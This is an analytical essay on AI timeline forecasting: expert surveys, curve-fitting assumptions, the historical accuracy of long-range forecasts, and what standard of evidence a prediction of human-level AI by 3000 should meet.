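The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, which has asked nearly the same questions several times since 2016. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* ran from June to August 2022 and covered authors from two major machine learning conferences. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which is the survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues, ran in October 2023 and covered people who had published in a wider range of leading venues. About 15% of the people contacted responded, so the results could be misleading if researchers who expect dramatic progress are more or less likely than others to respond.

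Repeating the questions lets researchers see how opinion changes. Other researchers ran a similar survey in 2019, but they reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so much of their data is hard to compare with the other surveys.

In the 2022 survey, the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in a later round. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for the automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

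Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It probably does, but less than it would if the methods were independent. The researchers, traders and modellers all read about the same new AI systems and read one another's forecasts. ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 surveys could have changed all their minds at once, whether or not it was good evidence about human-level AI.

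Wording can move these dates even further than a year of news did. The dates for automating every task and automating every occupation are 69 years apart. Neither effect brings a median close to the year 3000, since even 2164 is more than eight centuries earlier. But we can't tell from the medians whether the combined forecast reaches 60% or 99% by 3000.

Wording may matter more for distant dates, because people have less knowledge to correct for its influence. A survey that offers the periods "before 2100", "2100 to 2200" and "2200 to 3023" may encourage people to put some probability in each period because it is listed. If the survey offered only "before 2100" and "later", the same people might put less probability after 2100. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to one version or the other, much as Grace and colleagues did with questions that fixed the years and questions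 that fixed the probabilities.

### How a fitted curve creates a tail

Analysts usually ask each person for a few points, such as the chance of human-level AI within 20 years and within 50 years. They draw a smooth curve through each person's points so they can combine answers from people who gave different points. This works well enough between the points, but beyond the last one, the curve's shape depends on which formula the analyst picked.

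Suppose a researcher in 2026 is asked about only two dates, and gives human-level AI a 20% chance by 2046 and a 40% chance by 2076. All four curves below match both answers. The first three are standard formulas, and the fourth levels off at 60% to allow for a 40% chance that nobody ever builds human-level AI.

| Curve | By 2046 | By 2076 | By 2126 | By 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 20% | 40% | 62% | over 99.9% |
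| Lognormal | 20% | 40% | 58% | 95% |
| Log-logistic | 20% | 40% | 58% | 94% |
| Levels off at 60% | 20% | 40% | 54% | 60% |

The four curves are within eight percentage points of each other in 2126, but by the year 3000 they range from 60% to almost 100%. Nothing the researcher said favours one curve over the others. The standard formulas all approach 100% eventually, so an analyst who uses one assumes that somebody will build human-level AI, and attributes that assumption to a researcher who may think human-level AI is impossible.

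Her answers about 2046 and 2076 only set a minimum of 40% for 3000. Asking her about more near dates wouldn't help much, because a curve can fit her probabilities for 2036, 2046 and 2076 exactly and still level off at any probability above the last one. Someone would have to ask her about 3000 directly, or at least ask how likely it is that human-level AI will ever exist.

### The 2026 expert panel

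FRI now also runs a panel of experts who answer questions about AI at regular intervals. It asked them about AGI in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as AGI, AI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is close to this report's definition of human-level AI, but harder to meet in one way, because AI that only equalled a typical lawyer or accountant would not qualify.

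The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The median date of 2050 applies only to futures in which the panel agrees by 2100, so quoting these figures as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out a condition. As a rough calculation, someone who holds both median views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050, half of 80%. Her 50% date comes later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%.

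The condition also removes the part of the forecast that matters most for the year 3000. The remaining 20% covers AGI in 2110, AGI in 2900, and no AGI ever. If *s* is the share of that 20% in which AGI arrives between 2100 and 3000, then

P(*T* ≤ 3000) = 80% + *s* × 20%

The result is 80% if *s* is zero, 90% if it is one half, and 100% if it is one. The experts gave no estimate of *s*. Someone who expected AGI this century and was wrong might conclude that it needs more time or that it was never going to work, and these experts could well disagree about which.

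Strictly, the 80% is also a forecast that people will agree a machine has met the definition. Experts might argue for years about a machine that already met it, or declare success too early. Such a delay would hardly matter over the following nine centuries.

The experts' 80% in 2026 is lower than the 90% that FRI's sceptics gave in 2023, but the drop doesn't show that anyone has become more doubtful. The two forecasts came from different people and used different thresholds. A system could beat humans in 95% of economically relevant domains without beating top professionals in every occupation.

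### Why agreement counts for little without feedback

The sceptics, the worried participants and the 2026 experts all gave at least an 80% chance that some form of very capable AI would exist by 2100. How much should this sway someone who is undecided?

Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each expert is twice as likely to predict human-level AI if it is coming as if it isn't. If ten experts independently make that prediction, her odds should rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, her odds should rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. She also needs a reason to believe the "twice as likely" figure, and without resolved forecasts she has to guess how reliable the experts are as well as how independent.

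The participants in FRI's study were not independent. One sceptic explained a revision as "Doubling forecast in light of most people being above me. Wisdom of the crowds." This is a reasonable way for one person to try to be accurate, but it means his forecast adds less information to a count of opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events before 2030 would change the participants' minds. The most informative one for the sceptics was superforecasters becoming more concerned about AI. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they wouldn't change their forecasts at all if leading alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems do what people intend) halved their own estimates of the risk. A group can become unanimous without learning anything if its members mostly listen to colleagues who already agree with them.

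Some of the numbers were also quite arbitrary. One sceptic raised his forecast of existential catastrophe a hundredfold in two steps, and admitted that he had made the second "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The worried participants considered what it would mean if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events before 2030. After about ten minutes, they treated this as one of the most alarming possible signs. After about an hour, the median participant thought it would make an existential catastrophe *less* likely, and individual estimates of the risk in that case ran from 6% to 90%.

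None of this shows that the participants were careless. Their probabilities rarely contradicted one another, and FRI had to discard only 2% of their sets of forecasts. But consistent probabilities can still all be wrong.

The superforecasters have a track record, but mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence anyone can forecast technology well over long periods. They have since published the study in a peer-reviewed journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers can check how the study was run, but not whether its forecasts are accurate.

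Ezra Karger, an FRI researcher, makes a more modest case for collecting such numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says people who argue about AI policy already rely on forecasts but hardly ever state them. FRI wanted to record the beliefs of experts and of accurate forecasters, though "they might both be wrong". That seems a good reason to run the surveys, even for someone who gives their results little weight. Someone who had put human-level AI by 3000 at 5% should probably ask what the people who said 80% or 90% for this century know that she doesn't. If she learns their reasons and still disagrees, the number of people who hold the opposite view shouldn't change her estimate much further.

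## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Nobody can yet grade the experts' forecasts of human-level AI, but many older long-range forecasts on other subjects have passed their deadlines. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. Open Philanthropy, where he worked, makes such forecasts when deciding on grants, and he wanted to know how much it should rely on them.

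He first searched for studies that had graded large collections of long-range forecasts, and found a few, all with serious limitations. He then gathered some old forecasts to grade himself, but soon decided that the results wouldn't be worth the effort. Finally, he paid the researchers behind one unusually transparent study to carry out another, but its results were also hard to learn from. He concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises about how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be.

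### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it only did well on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the forecast is true on one reading and false on another. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easier to grade because we know what to measure.

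Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1980, a forecaster predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. To grade this, you have to decide where each city ends. The researchers Muehlhauser hired could also find figures only for years other than 2000, so they had to guess.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, or used words like "likely", which readers interpret very differently. We therefore can't check their calibration.

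A high score may only mean that the predictions were easy. Dan Luu, a blogger who graded the records of well-known forecasters, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's rash ones. To tell skill from caution, we would need to know how well a simple method, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated people at the time, would have done on the same questions, and that information is usually missing.

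The forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the results. Studies that found one method more accurate than another were seldom designed to show why, so it is hard to know what to copy. He also wasn't sure that the old forecasts were similar enough to Open Philanthropy's own for it to learn anything from them.

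Forecasters who predict human-level AI by 3000 can avoid some of these faults. They can define the machine, state a probability, and use elapsed time as a crude baseline. But they have no personal incentive to be accurate, since nobody can prove them wrong until 3001.

### Inventions by the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the most respected books of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century.

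The list is unusually easy to grade, and Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, did so with a panel of eight experts. Each expert independently gave every forecast a score from 1 to 5:

1. "Bingo", a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not yet"
4. "Oops", just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

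A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The four best-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers" and cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". The four worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Albright found that accuracy varied widely between fields, and three of the four best-rated forecasts were about computers or communications.

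Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that we can't tell whether 45% is a good result, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 innovations. But we can compare the result with how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so anything on the first list should have had a probability above 83%. If they expected at least 83 of the 100 to come true and 45 did, they were hugely overconfident.

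Karnofsky is more forgiving in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked Arb Research, a consulting group, to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories, so he wasn't picking people for having been right. Arb took predictions only from their nonfiction, of which it collected about a third. It also rated each prediction's difficulty, from something generally known at the time to something no existing trend suggested.

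The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones.

| Writer | All predictions correct | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. But he wrongly predicted that much ground traffic would travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concludes that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish mainly because they state them too confidently. He expects today's AI forecasts to do better because far more work has gone into them.

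Karnofsky had a stake in the answer, because he was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history and wanted readers to take such forecasts seriously. The dates in the table are also less reliable than they look, because most of the predictions had no clear deadline and Arb gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

Luu disagrees with Karnofsky about futurists in general. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower hit rates, including 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 3% for Michio Kaku. Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who grades it. An admirer credited him with 86%, citing a list of his predictions on Wikipedia, and Luu got 7% from the same list. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, which looked at predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About half of his predictions for 2009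 were at least roughly true, but false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

The grades in these studies are too far apart to justify applying a hit rate from any of them to AI. Luu's description of how people went wrong is more useful. The worst forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject and never seriously examined their past mistakes. The better ones knew their subject in depth, but Luu picked them from memory, so his comparison can't prove that deep knowledge made them accurate.

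### Scoring probabilities after 25 years

The longest careful test of forecasts with stated probabilities is in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities that national borders would change or that regions would break away. Some participants specialised in these subjects, and the others were well-educated generalists. The answers could be scored by 2022.

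Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is

(*f* − *x*)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
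| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Always predicting the true average rate | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Nobody could have used the method in the last row at the time, because it requires knowing how often the events would happen. The nuclear specialists still beat it easily over 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The border specialists did no better than the generalists, and errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

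So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which a few sceptics had called impossible. Tetlock and colleagues claim little more than that. They had chosen things that change slowly to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

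The nuclear questions also differ from a question about human-level AI because, by 1988, forecasters already knew that nuclear weapons worked and which countries had tried to build them. Forecasting human-level AI is more like forecasting in 1900 whether anyone would ever invent a nuclear weapon.

If the hazard rate is constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts by less than a constant rate implies. They may have stayed too close to their first number, or they may have thought that the risk would fall. If they stayed too close to their first number over 25 years, people could make a much larger error over a thousand, and give a chance of AI by 3000 that is too low to fit their own near-term forecasts.

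The 1997 participants also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within a hundred years. The specialists gave this a 40% chance and the generalists 42%, and the final scores will not be available until 2097. Tetlock and colleagues tried to estimate how accuracy would decline over such periods by fitting a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasts about borders, according to that curve, become no better than always answering 50% soon after 50 years. A curve based on three horizons is weak evidence about accuracy at 50 years, and I would not expect it to hold at 1,000 years.

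They also calculated how a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have changed the scores. The specialists had thought such a war less likely than the generalists did, so the specialists would have scored worse. Even people with a good record on other questions can be badly wrong about a single event.

### AI in about twenty years

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

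The predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, or the year itself if someone gave a year with a 50% chance. He also had to interpret phrases such as "during this century". He kept the dates from predictions of AI a little above or below human level. He then marked each prediction as from an expert, such as an AI researcher, or a non-expert, such as a journalist.

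Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved predictions of dates.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the common joke that AI researchers predict a breakthrough just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Predicting a breakthrough in about twenty years has a different attraction, because that is soon enough to make someone's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will hold the prediction against them during their career.

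Their evidence for a cluster at 16 to 25 years is fairly weak, as they admit, since two-thirds of the experts gave some other figure. Two groups can also give similar dates for different reasons, and one can still be more accurate. But there are good reasons to expect experts to do badly here. People become good at judgments they make often and whose results they see quickly, but nobody has ever seen human-level AI arrive. It may also require ideas nobody has had yet, which is the same reason mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture.

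The collection is less informative about distant dates. Only seven of the 95 predictions were for years after 2100, but we can't conclude that almost everyone who thought about the matter expected AI by then, because people who think it will never arrive have no date to publish and those who expect it in eight hundred years have little reason to publish one.

Forecasts that stay the same number of years away are a problem in surveys too. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, which both asked when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high school essay. The median change in the predicted dates was three years, halfway between the zero expected if researchers had kept to their original dates and the six expected if they had always said "ten years from now".

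### Too fast, then too slow

The best-known mistakes in AI forecasting overestimate progress. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Most of the failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection also date from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s.

More recently, researchers' forecasts have tended to be too late rather than too early. Alexander graded the 2016 survey and found that six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later, which is about the best result anyone could hope for. In the 2022 survey, nine arrived earlier and none later. Five of these were tasks that ChatGPT could do when it came out three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

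The count of nine to zero exaggerates how pessimistic the researchers were. Alexander graded the answers about a year after the survey, and every median date was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late yet. He also found that the researchers had given eight of the 32 milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did, which is stronger evidence of pessimism. We would expect well-calibrated forecasters to have at most about three such surprises. The eight weren't independent, since a single system was responsible for several of them, but the result is still poor.

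Some of the researchers' mistakes were about what AI could already do. A program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet in 2022 the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Researchers who work on robot arms may not have heard about the poker program. The order in which the surveyed researchers expected AI to achieve the tasks also had almost no correlation with the actual order.

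Forecasters who specialise in AI progress have made similar mistakes. Cotra found her forecasts for software much too conservative, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that the median expert on its panel appears to underestimate the pace of progress.

The two kinds of error don't cancel out, because they concern different things. Simon was wrong about when machines would do everything people do, while the 2022 researchers were wrong about separate tasks such as poker and essays. A forecaster could pick too late a date for each task on a list and still pick too early a date for one machine to do all the work that isn't on it. The recent surprises are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AI will be slow, but they don't show that a forecast of human-level AI for 2035 is more likely to be right than Simon's was for 1985.

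### What carries over to the year 3000

None of these studies scored a forecast of close to a thousand years, which would require a probability recorded around 1026. The year 3000 is 974 years away, almost forty times as far as the longest forecasts Tetlock and colleagues scored. We can't infer how accurate a forecast over that period would be from their specialists' success or from Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence.

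But the record does give evidence about the kinds of mistakes forecasters make, and the most common one, getting the timing wrong, matters much less when the deadline is the year 3000. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, from wide reading rather than a systematic survey, that futurists have been far better at predicting what will be feasible than when. Simon predicted twenty years, and more than sixty have passed, so his estimate was too short by a factor of at least three. If someone today predicts human-level AI in twenty years, the wait could be 48 times as long and it would still arrive before 3000.

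This argument only works if delays eventually end. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medical progress would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so their remaining years would never run out. By 2016, according to Luu, he was predicting this for 2029, which was thirteen years away. A later deadline doesn't help if the predicted date keeps being postponed by more than a year each year.

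A later deadline also doesn't help a forecast that failed because people didn't want the thing it predicted. Two of the worst failures on Kahn and Wiener's list were human hibernation lasting months and the use of nuclear explosions to dig harbours. Nobody knew how to do the first, and somebody might still work it out by 2600. Engineers in 1967 already knew how to set off a nuclear explosion, but other ways of digging were good enough and didn't leave the harbour radioactive. Asimov's forecast of floating traffic failed for a similar reason, as hovercraft existed when he wrote but wheels were cheaper.

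Moving Kahn and Wiener's deadline from 2000 to 3000 would raise their hit rate from 45% to 100% if all their misses were merely late, but would leave it at 45% if the misses were all predictions that will never come true, like nuclear excavation. The true figure is presumably in between, but we can't work it out from the original hit rate alone.

A forecaster can usually assume that people will want roughly the same things in twenty years, but not in a thousand. Medieval alchemists wanted to turn lead into gold. Physicists can now do it, a few atoms at a time, but nobody makes jewellery that way because mining is much cheaper. People might likewise build thousands of specialised programs that do nearly all the work they care about, and never bother to build one that can do virtually any cognitive task.

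Human-level AI is less likely to be abandoned as a goal than nuclear excavation was, because it covers most of the work people are paid to do in offices. A later generation can also take up a goal that an earlier one dropped, and the forecast comes true if a single group succeeds once. Still, anyone defending a high probability for 3000 should probably spend less time on whether progress doubles every four months or every seven, and more on why people in 2400 would still be trying after four centuries of failure.

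## What standard of proof such a prediction should meet

Nobody has a record of accurate thousand-year forecasts, so anyone who predicts human-level AI by 3000 has to justify the prediction in another way. People disagree about what justification would be enough. Some ask for an argument close to a proof, and others want the forecaster to have done well on similar questions. Some will accept a probability backed by good reasons, and some think nobody should give a number at all.

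### Faith and the singularity

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, compare people who expect superhuman AI with people who believe in miracles on faith alone, an attitude philosophers call fideism. They leave open whether the singularity will happen, but claim that its believers lack the support that science and engineering demand.

One proposed test applies to events that are weighty, unseen and far from the present. An event is weighty if knowing it was coming would make rational people significantly change their beliefs and behaviour. Under this test, belief in such an event rests on faith unless the believer perceives the event directly or has a deductive argument for it with good enough premises.

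Bringsjord and colleagues judge the premises of an argument for such a prediction on a scale borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. In the middle are "counterbalanced" claims, which a rational person wouldn't bet for or against. Above that, a claim can be probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident (like the coffee cup in front of you) or certain (like 1 = 1). Weak rationalists require premises that are at least probable, moderate rationalists require evident ones, and strong rationalists, including Bringsjord and colleagues, require certain ones.

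They apply the test to the argument of Good and Chalmers:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, it will create AI above the human level.
3. If there is AI above the human level, it will create superintelligence.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to attack its premises. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that human minds might compute things that no ordinary computer can. Nobody has ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt, so the first premise can't be certain or evident. They add that in 2012 nobody could see human-level AI approaching. A sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any machine, and no machine could turn the mathematical descriptions in a beginners' programming course into working programs.

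Bringsjord and colleagues also argue against the weaker claim that the premises are probable. They say that people have been trying to mechanise reasoning since Aristotle and that machines still program worse than a mediocre novice, but they concede that this "isn't much of an argument". They rely more on the point that anyone who calls superhuman AI probable should be able to explain what the extra intelligence would consist of, and they found no explanation in the literature. Extra speed wouldn't count, they argue, because we already know an algorithm for perfect chess and wouldn't be very impressed by aliens whose hardware was fast enough to run it.

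In a reply that appears after the chapter, Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the idea of the singularity, imagines a machine that converses so well that judges can't tell it from a person, and that is then run much faster. He calls this "weak superhumanity" and expects real superhuman intelligence to involve a lot more. His example is specific enough to predict, even without a theory of intelligence. In 1900, an athletics fan could have predicted that somebody would eventually run a mile in under four minutes without knowing how that runner's body would differ from other people's.

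A reader in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* objected that Bringsjord can't know what "fideist" means, because he admits there are arguments for the singularity and sets out to debunk them. Under the chapter's definition, someone whose only arguments have a weak premise is still a fideist. But then the word means little more than "someone who finds the first premise likelier than Bringsjord does", so the two sides might as well argue about the premise.

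The weak version of the test is also too easy to pass. If each of the three steps has a 60% chance of happening, given the ones before it, every premise is probable, but the chance of superintelligence is only 0.6³, or 22%. The steps need to average about 80% before the conclusion is more likely than not. A chain of uncertain steps is usually weaker than any one of them, although Bringsjord and colleagues say that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link.

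### The same test for 2045 and 3000

Bringsjord and colleagues consider only predictions for less than a century ahead, and set aside Chalmers's "within centuries" as too long to count as the foreseeable future. Their criticism therefore covers a singularity in 2045, but to apply it to a prediction for 3000 we have to change the date in its premises.

Neither prediction can meet the strong or moderate standard, and nobody will perceive superhuman AI until it exists. The two predictions differ on the weak standard. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 60% chance by 2040, and each of the next two steps a 50% chance of happening in the five years after that. This gives superhuman AI a 15% chance by 2045, so if she believes it will arrive by then, the charge of fideism seems fair. For the year 3000, she might give the three steps chances of 85%, 95% and 90%, because they can take centuries,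 and the combined chance is then 73%. She can believe that prediction without relying on faith, even if her figures are wrong.

Time also affects the two objections to the first premise differently. If minds can do things that ordinary computers can't, waiting until 3000 won't help unless engineers build some other kind of device. But the toddler and the programming course were evidence about how far AI had got in 2012. Language models now hold conversations and write beginners' programs from a description, so anyone who found that evidence persuasive then should now think the first premise more likely.

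A prediction for 3000 may not be weighty, because learning today that somebody would build superhuman AI in 2900 might not change your plans. In that case the test would not apply, and the prediction would need no more support than an ordinary belief about the future. For weighty events, the strong standard is too strict. Almost no belief about the distant future would meet it, not even the belief that there will still be wars in 2200.

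### A record on similar questions

The economist David Friedman writes in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the Cato Institute, that a confident prediction a century ahead is "worth very nearly nothing" on any major issue except the orbits of asteroids. He was answering a sceptic, the law professor Ryan Calo, who had claimed that AI was "somewhere between a century and infinity away" from approximating all of human cognition and had cited an "overwhelming scientific consensus".

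Friedman agreed that human-level AI was unlikely in the next decade or two but objected to Calo's confidence about later dates. Before the program AlphaGo beat a human champion at Go, experts had expected that to take at least another five to ten years. In the 1960s, the consensus was that population growth would doom much of the world to worsening poverty, and Paul Ehrlich predicted that famines in the 1970s would kill hundreds of millions. Instead, extreme poverty fell steeply.

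These examples show that a consensus can be confident and wrong, but most concern forecasts of about a decade, so they don't directly show how bad forecasts of a century are. Friedman's remark counts against a 1% chance of human-level AI by 3000 as much as against a 99% chance, since both are confident, but someone who says 60% can accept it. Friedman also predicts in the same essay that such technologies, if they are possible, will probably arrive, since only one country has to allow them.

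In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more detailed case about a narrower subject, the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. She can use past cases, as an insurer does when it bases a driver's premium on the accidents of similar drivers. She can use a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they work out the risk of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones. Or she can ask people to trust her judgment because she has been right before.

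They argue that none of these works for extinction by AI, because it has no close precedent and no established theory, and people's judgments of the risk differ enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

A good record wouldn't settle who was right, because scores hardly detect errors about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by very little. With the lowest permitted forecast written as ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart by Brier score grows roughly as

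1 / ε⁶

For ε = 0.01 that is a trillion forecasts. The logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more harshly, needs about a hundred million.

That difficulty mostly disappears for human-level AI by 3000, because few people give it a tiny probability. If each event on a list has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has about a 95% chance of scoring better than one who says 50% after roughly sixty independent forecasts. But we still lack similar cases, since nobody has sixty finished forecasts about whether people would invent something within a thousand years.

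### What the tournament's first results show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

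Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate change in every field. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about the risks by 2100. We therefore can't yet pick the people with the best short-term scores and adopt their opinions about distant events.

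Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, described a related conflict in a comment on Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI* (2023). He thought some of Kurzweil's predictions were based on little more than extending exponential curves. But many of Kurzweil's earlier predictions had come true, more than Norvig's had, so Norvig trusted Kurzweil's predictions over his own. He hadn't resolved this conflict, and it seems hard to resolve, because the number of Kurzweil's predictions counted as correct depends so much on who grades them.

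Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones if the outcome is unambiguous, and they don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work or as help for private decisions. They do object to basing public policy on extinction forecasts. They put the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, because a government should be able to justify such a restriction to the people it affects.

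A reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse. The reader is right about that claim. But a rule about who must justify a ban can still make sense when nobody knows the risk, just as a court can acquit a defendant without being sure that he is innocent. The rule concerns the use of state power and doesn't help estimate how likely human-level AI is by 3000.

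### Karnofsky's starting points

In Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, the burden of proof depends on the starting probability. Many people find his forecasts too wild, and he suggests that they have in mind a simple comparison that makes the claim look unlikely. For example, if a friend says that his start-up will be the next Google, you think of the huge number of start-ups that weren't, and the friend has to explain why his is different.

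For AI, people can choose among several comparisons. Karnofsky gave a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, a randomly chosen one has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the most important. He replies that this century isn't random, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before them. Even so, he gets about 1 in 1,000 from his own calculation, which is based on when people might launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation, and he accepts that he still needs evidence to close a gap of about a hundredfold.

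Bayes' rule gives the size of this burden:

new odds = starting odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by then at about two-thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. To move from Davidson's odds to his own, Karnofsky needs evidence that is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and he can reasonably call that a modest burden.

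The next table does the same for an 80% chance of human-level AI by 3000. The first three starting points come from Davidson's formula. The last uses Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000 for each century and is very strict, because human-level AI doesn't require anyone to settle the galaxy.

| Starting point | Probability by 3000 | Strength of evidence needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| First-year chance of 1 in 300 | 73% | 1.5 times |
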